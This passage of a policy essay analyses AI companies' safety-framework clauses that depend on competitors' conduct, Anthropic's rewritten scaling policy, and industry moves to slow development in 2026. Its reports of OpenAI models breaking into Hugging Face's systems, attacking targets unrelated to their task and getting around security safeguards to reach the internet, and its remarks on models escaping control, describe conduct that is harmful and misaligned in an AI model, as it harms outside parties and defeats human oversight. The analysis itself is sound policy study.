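Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their clauses in any detail, and both relied on this reasoning. None of the six companies wrote that it was worried about losing business. Williams and colleagues think this worry may also be a motive, since safeguards take time and money. They add, though, that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

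Another defence of these clauses comes from game theory. By publishing one, a company threatens retaliation and so warns rivals that any advantage from cutting corners will be brief. The option of including such a clause might also persuade a nervous company to adopt a safety framework at all, because it knows it won't have to keep every promise while rivals cut corners.

The clauses are poorly designed as deterrents. Retaliation deters best if it ends when the rival improves, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained when it would restore its safeguards. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the careless developer, which is better for the public but weakens the deterrent because that developer keeps part of its advantage. When companies retaliate by lowering safeguards, much of the harm falls on people outside the industry.

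### GovAI's objections

To use such a clause correctly, a company has to make three judgments about a model it did not build and usually cannot inspect.

A company that invokes such a clause has to decide whether the rival's model has really passed a dangerous threshold. Developers find this difficult even with their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, the company may have to rely on published test results that use different methods, or on exaggerated press releases. If it overestimates the model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

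The company then has to decide whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Some are secret for commercial or security reasons, and others leave no obvious trace in the model's answers. Two companies may also get equally good results with different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge a competitor's safeguards when they seem to lack rigorous ways to judge their own. Joint tests like those OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 could help.

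Finally, the company has to judge whether total risk would stay about the same. If it gets each of the three judgments right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only about half the time. Its mistakes may not be random, because companies have a commercial reason to think well of their own safeguards and badly of their competitors'.

The judgment about total risk depends on how people use the models. In the example above, everyone who wanted a weapon chose the unguarded model. Suppose instead that half of them use the careful company's model, perhaps because they have never heard of the other one or find it harder to run. With safeguards, only 1% of those users succeed, and the expected total across both models is 5.5 successes. If the careful company removes its safeguards, the total rises to ten, although the most dangerous model in the world is no more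 dangerous than before.

Someone might also combine the two models. One could be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the software for it, so together they would give more help than either would alone. Williams and colleagues think a second unguarded model would probably add at least some help in this way.

The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a user's delusions, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second company that drops its protections adds its own customers to those at risk. The risk also grows with the number of models that might escape human control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Models that escaped might also make each other more dangerous.

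Lowering safeguards could also cause legal trouble. A company that has already protected its users against a danger would struggle to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. Pointing out that competitors were just as careless would not always help. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all of them liable.

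### A tenth at a time

Safety standards could fall suddenly even if every company assessed its competitors perfectly. Suppose four developers each block 90% of attempts at misuse and a fifth blocks only 50%. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the fifth would let each of the four drop to just above 50%. The share of attempts that got past them would rise from 10% to almost 50%, and each could still truthfully tell the public it was more careful than the worst developer. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but that condition depends on the company's own judgment.

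This condition at least stops companies from undercutting one another in turn, because a company that must keep stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to cannot use the clause to become the least careful developer. Anthropic's 2024 version did not rule this out.

Standards could also fall slowly, because each company regards a small increase in risk as acceptable. If each release is allowed to raise the existing risk by 10%, ten releases could multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), and twenty by about 6.7. Each increase looks small because the company compares it with a level of risk that earlier releases have already raised.

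Keeping the baseline fixed would slow this growth but not stop it. If each release could add only a tenth of the *original* risk, ten releases would still double the total. Stopping the growth requires a limit on total risk, which a single developer cannot enforce. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, warned in June 2025 that comparisons of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that common practices might help.

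In their GovAI analysis, Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a useful measure in general, but argue that nobody should treat comparison with competitors as good practice without much more analysis and public debate. They identify ways the clauses could fail, but do not try to measure how much any clause has changed a company's safeguards. They left proposals for industry and government to later briefs.

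### Astra, August 2026

A choice OpenAI faced in August 2026 shows how such a clause might benefit it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. For example, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had also discovered that another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

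OpenAI tightened its rules and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. For two weeks, it stopped one type of training on models intended for release, and it put its largest planned run of that type on hold. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

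The two August announcements explain these decisions without mentioning the competitor-dependent clause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, did mention other developers, but as a reason for more precautions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

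This is some evidence that a company will accept a delay under its framework while it has close competitors, but it is a poor test of the clause, because OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that Anthropic lacked comparable safeguards. Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class models until it had better safeguards.

If OpenAI used the clause, the public should find out, because the company promised to announce it. Outsiders would have more trouble noticing if Meta, Microsoft or Amazon decided a model was acceptable because similar ones were available. That reasoning could appear only in an internal risk assessment.

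### Weakened pledges to pause

The clearest evidence that developers have retreated is in their promises to stop. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits, "some citing competitor-contingent conditions". Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". These four companies still received the highest grades for their safety frameworks, from a B− for Anthropic to a C− for Meta.

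The finding supports GovAI's worry that comparison with competitors can weaken commitments. It does not establish that the clauses caused the retreat, since a company that wants more freedom can rewrite its framework whether or not the framework contains such a clause. An exception that a company must announce may be better than a quiet revision. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, although the panel was independent.

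The institute noticed the same condition in the companies' public statements. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several leading companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Neither had promised to move first. Anthropic departed from that position in a limited way that November, when it delayed its next training run.

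### How much came from the early work

The frameworks share an argument with the early research on races, but their drafters may not have taken it from there. The best-documented influences are those of one framework on another. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. In its 2026 legal document, OpenAI credited the nonprofit METR with first proposing this type of policy.

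OpenAI's clause is the closest in wording to the early papers. It uses the phrase "race to the bottom", and its conditions address problems that Askell and colleagues raised at OpenAI in 2019, such as how a developer can prove that it is being careful. But the phrase was common by 2025, and Askell and Brundage had both left OpenAI by then. The 2019 paper may have shaped how people at the company thought about competition, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that it did.

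Two of Anthropic's founders, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had contributed to the early work, so they knew the argument long before the company wrote its 2023 exception. That work probably influenced the exception, but their involvement does not show who drafted the wording or why.

Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that some safeguards protect society only if "all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is a collective action problem, though DeepMind did not use the term. LaCroix and Mohseni's simulation has the same feature, but the only link between the two is that their arguments are similar.

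The provisions at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon probably have a different origin. They focus on how much a model adds to what people can already do, an issue that was prominent in the debate over whether developers should let anyone download their models. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics of open models should compare the dangers with those of existing technology such as the internet. This comparison is a way to measure harm, and a company could make it even if it had no competitors.

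The early research is more clearly connected to critics of the clauses. Dafoe's Oxford programme became GovAI. Jonas Freund co-wrote GovAI's brief, and Jide Alaga commented on it. The two had proposed coordinated pausing in 2023, when Freund wrote under the name Jonas Schuett. Robert Trager, who co-wrote two of the later race models, sat on the panel that graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute.

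## Clauses that tighten safeguards when rivals are careful

In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reversed the clause that depended on its competitors. Since October 2024, the company had required certain safeguards but allowed itself to lower them if a rival was careless. Under the new clause, some of Anthropic's strictest promises take effect only if its rivals are careful or far behind. Four smaller revisions followed, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the current one.

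### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason for rewriting the policy. The total risk from AI depends on what several developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

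In the stag hunt, a company that is careful alone gets the low payoff b. Anthropic argues that the public loses too, because the company most concerned about safety can no longer compete. That is plausible for a pause of a year or more, but much less convincing for a pause of two months, after which a company would still have its staff, its existing models and most of its customers.

Anthropic had previously promised more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and release if it could not add those measures in time. Anthropic's rewrite described this old commitment as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, but it was never quite that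 firm, because the 2024 exception had allowed for careless rivals.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to carry out whatever others do, from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans hardly differ from the standard it recommends to everyone. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its existing filters, access controls and protections against theft, which it expects to meet that standard.

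The gap is widest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that it has contained several dangers. Neither a user backed by a powerful state nor an employee, including the chief executive, should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting this standard would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

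Anthropic's own plan for the same systems is a list of activities. The company will fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It will also examine how its models behave, and train its own testers until they find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do the same. A company can do all this and still have a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledged that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

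The firmest new requirements are about what Anthropic must publish. Every three to six months, it has to release a *Risk Report* in which it estimates the danger that remains despite its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that danger. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

Under the industry recommendations, developers should protect their models against the strongest likely thieves, but companies that belong to a credible safety regime need not count each other among those thieves. If every leading developer joined, each could spend less on guarding against the others, which could offset part of the cost of cooperating. In the stag hunt, this would raise a, the payoff when both sides cooperate.

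### Three promises about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a narrower form of the pledge to pause in an appendix on competitors. The appendix sets out three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
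|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | "Strong evidence" about all of them | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and release as needed until it does |
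| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

When Anthropic is clearly ahead, it can keep its promise without trusting anyone. It is then like the leader in the 2013 race model when capabilities are public, which takes exactly as many precautions as its margin over the runner-up allows. The promise also weakens as Anthropic keeps it, because delaying shrinks its lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, the promise lapses after a four-month delay, whether or not the model is safe by then.

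The promise to match careful competitors is a strategy for an assurance game. Anthropic will cooperate if it is confident enough that the others are cooperating, and it gives up the chance to overtake them by being less careful. A rival that believed this could take precautions with less fear of losing ground to Anthropic. If two companies made the same promise, they could settle into either of the two equilibria of the stag hunt. They could keep each other careful indefinitely, or each could wait for the other to prove itself first, so that neither promise ever took effect.

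Anthropic has set its standard of evidence higher than the game requires. Suppose it has three relevant competitors and thinks each is 90% likely to have adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is about 73%, which is above the trust threshold of 2/3 in the earlier example, so being careful would be the better choice. But a 27% chance that at least one competitor is careless is hard to reconcile with "strong evidence" that all of them are careful, so the promise would not bind.

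The rewrite also changes what happens when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Under the 2024 exception, it had no grounds for lowering its safeguards in that case, whereas now it has no duty to delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to decide whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its best judgment.

The promise to copy a better safeguard is the easiest of the three to keep, and the only one that doesn't depend on the highly capable threshold. It puts part of the race to the top in writing. Because it covers only safeguards Anthropic could add at no greater cost than its competitor, it might spread a better filter quickly. It would do little for a precaution that causes months of delay, the kind competitors have been slowest to copy.

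### One careless rival

The appendix does not require any delay in the situation that worried Anthropic most. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors have highly capable models, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and its competitors are not all careful, so a single careless company releases it from both promises to delay. If the careful competitor had the same policy, it would be released too, although the two companies might still reduce the total risk by holding back.

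Anthropic's own plans would still apply, along with its duty to publish Risk Reports. It would have further duties if it judged the industry-wide risk to be high and used marginal risk to help justify going ahead. It would then have to do the following:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors
- explain how this comparison affected its assessment
- set out the benefits of continuing
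- describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. If marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that can elect most of its members would both have to approve the report.

These rules require more explanation and oversight than the 2024 exception did, but they do not set a minimum level of safety. Comparison with a careless rival, which in the 2024 policy was a reason to depart from required safeguards, is now an ordinary part of deciding whether to proceed.

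Anthropic can always choose to pause. In April 2026, after questions from readers, it added a sentence to make this explicit, and the current version says that the company would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the appendix does not cover. A competitor cannot rely on this when making its own plans, because Anthropic remains free not to pause.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

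Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold on which its promises to delay depend. In February, it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI itself. In July, it added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help.

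The threshold is now met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly contributes substantially to the doubling and even faster progress seems likely to follow.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A company that doubled its pace would have to achieve that 81-fold increase in a single year.

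On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on current models. In an assessment published a day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold.

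The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That part was almost certainly the threshold for automated AI research, which is also the threshold that defines a highly capable model. Anthropic's decision was a forecast, so it does not show that such a model already existed. But the promise for when Anthropic is ahead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them, and it was still "evaluating the implications".

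The decision had been close for months. The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to private data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. A policy that depends so heavily on one number is hard to apply when the number is this uncertain.

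Reaching the threshold obliges Anthropic to delay only if it also has a clear lead or its competitors are careful, and probably neither was true in November. Amodei wrote that month that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. In September, he had written that AI was playing a growing role in building its successors across the industry. He had also written that several companies, including Anthropic, had suffered incidents similar to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, though less severe. Strong evidence that every competitor had contained catastrophic risk would have been hard to find.

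### Was it a broken promise?

Critics objected to the new policy as soon as it came out. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Someone who took a job at Anthropic because the company had promised to stop if necessary has a fair complaint. The promise was most valuable for occasions when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before any arose.

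The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would have liked. The company was therefore approaching one of its own limits when it dropped its earlier pledge to pause. But announcing the change in advance was better than formally keeping the pledge and evading it later.

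Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, defended the decision to TIME magazine. He thought that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is hard to square with the race to the top, in which Anthropic believes its example leads rivals to adopt better practices, because Kaplan assumed that rivals would not respond to a pause. He may be right about both, since rivals would give up much more by copying a pause than by copying a filter or a report.

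Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted policies of this kind before he joined Anthropic, made a different argument on the forum LessWrong. If a rule automatically stops a company's work when a danger appears, he argued, its staff have a reason to conclude that the danger is not there. Without such a rule, they can assess the risk more honestly. The events of November give this argument some support, because Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast when it could have waited for clearer data. It might have been slower to do so if the declaration had forced it to stop. The drawback is that warnings become easier to give because they commit the company to less.

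The old policy had influence beyond Anthropic. GovAI credits safety frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws now impose some duties that Anthropic cannot drop by rewriting its policy, but they do not restore the original pledge to stop.

### Trying to supply the evidence

A promise to match careful competitors has no effect if they cannot show that they are careful. From July 2026, people at the leading companies took several steps that could help. Each can be judged by what a rival can verify, what a company gives up by going first and whether American law allows it.

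| Step | What a rival can verify | Cost of going first | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Who signed it | Very low | Courts generally protect joint appeals to the government |
| Outside evaluators inside a company, from September | What the evaluators are free to publish | Some risk to secrets and reputation | Each company can invite its own |
| Shared limits among companies in democracies, proposed | Compliance, if every company has evaluators | Low if all start together | Limits on speed may break competition law |
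| Coordination with authoritarian governments, proposed | Very little so far | High if the other side cheats | Governments can negotiate it |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Little without evaluators | At least six weeks | A company can decide alone |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, November | Little without evaluators | Two weeks' use of each new model in capabilities research | A company can decide alone |

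The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies. They included Amodei and Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories warned that automated research could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

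John Schulman, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and was by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge". A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Askell and colleagues had argued that companies need to know that their concerns are shared. After July, no leading developer could reasonably think that its rivals' senior staff were indifferent to the danger. But the signatories spoke for themselves and did not bind their employers, so a chief scientist's concern is weak evidence that a company will delay its next model.

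### The September plan

Amodei's September essay went further by proposing a way to check. He wanted a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

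He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too simple to act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believed that the models of 2026 could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown helps only if researchers know how to use the time and their company gives them the staff and computing power to do so.

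Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps don't have to happen strictly in that order, but the later ones depend on someone being able to tell whether a company is keeping its commitments.

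The evaluators are meant to confirm that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to working with such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and had begun doing so by the end of November.

METR's review of the August Risk Report gives some idea of what a rival might learn from an outside review. METR published its conclusion, which was less comfortable than Anthropic's. It could also tell readers when Anthropic had removed private information and whether METR's findings depended on it. But Anthropic had the right to remove that information, and it aimed to take out anything that could speed up other developers. Those competitors are the readers who most need assurance, but Anthropic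 has the most reason to hide the details from them, so they have to rely on METR's word.

A competitor may be able to learn that Anthropic postponed training a model without knowing how Anthropic trains it. Evaluators would find it harder to determine whether Anthropic's safeguards are as good as OpenAI's, because they would first need a common standard and similar access to both companies.

### How Altman and Musk replied

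The four biggest AI developers responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*.

A company that intended to keep racing could have published the same words, because they required no sacrifice and might persuade a competitor to slow down. But they did make it slightly more embarrassing to attack a rival for its caution. They also carried a legal risk, since the subscribers who sued the companies six days later used such statements as evidence of an illegal agreement.

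Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment within hours. This is a good example of how conditional cooperation could begin, with a step that exposes each company to moderate risk and that the other can see. Musk's three words included no comparable promise.

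OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A competitor could infer from this that OpenAI was willing to lose time after a serious failure, but not that it would stop without one.

### The November delay

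On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said that Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights and better align its behaviour with what people intend, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

In addition to the six-week delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to other work, including alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Moving staff could matter more than the delay. Several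 models of AI races assume that developers cannot change how fast safety research advances, but Anthropic was trying to speed it up.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

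The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic had not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep finding better methods while they wait and use them in the next training run. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

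These two judgments are compatible, because a company can give up much of its lead without slowing the whole field much. Anthropic's stated aims for the delay were to make the model harder to steal and better behaved, and Lifland's figure of two or three days measures neither. The delay would have been worthwhile if the extra work prevented one theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they otherwise would have.

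Rivals would have trouble confirming the delay themselves, because they can see when Anthropic releases a model but not when it would otherwise have started training one. Embedded evaluators could check this against internal plans. Shareholders offer a weaker safeguard. Anthropic had become a listed company eleven days earlier, and shareholders could sue if its chief executive misled them about something so important to its business.

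Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve later models. Lifland's group estimates that if a company followed a rule like this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Evaluators with access to a company's computer logs could check compliance fairly easily, though Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

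Amodei suggested that the law require a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. With a legal requirement, the companies would also not have to trust each other over who goes first. Amodei also wanted the law to block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

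Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The two companies now agree on much in principle, but their proposals differ enough that neither could yet say precisely what the other would have to do to keep its side of a bargain.

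An American agreement would leave out China. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead would allow, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. By November, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each side could use it to warn the other about an accident, but not to find out whether the other had slowed down.
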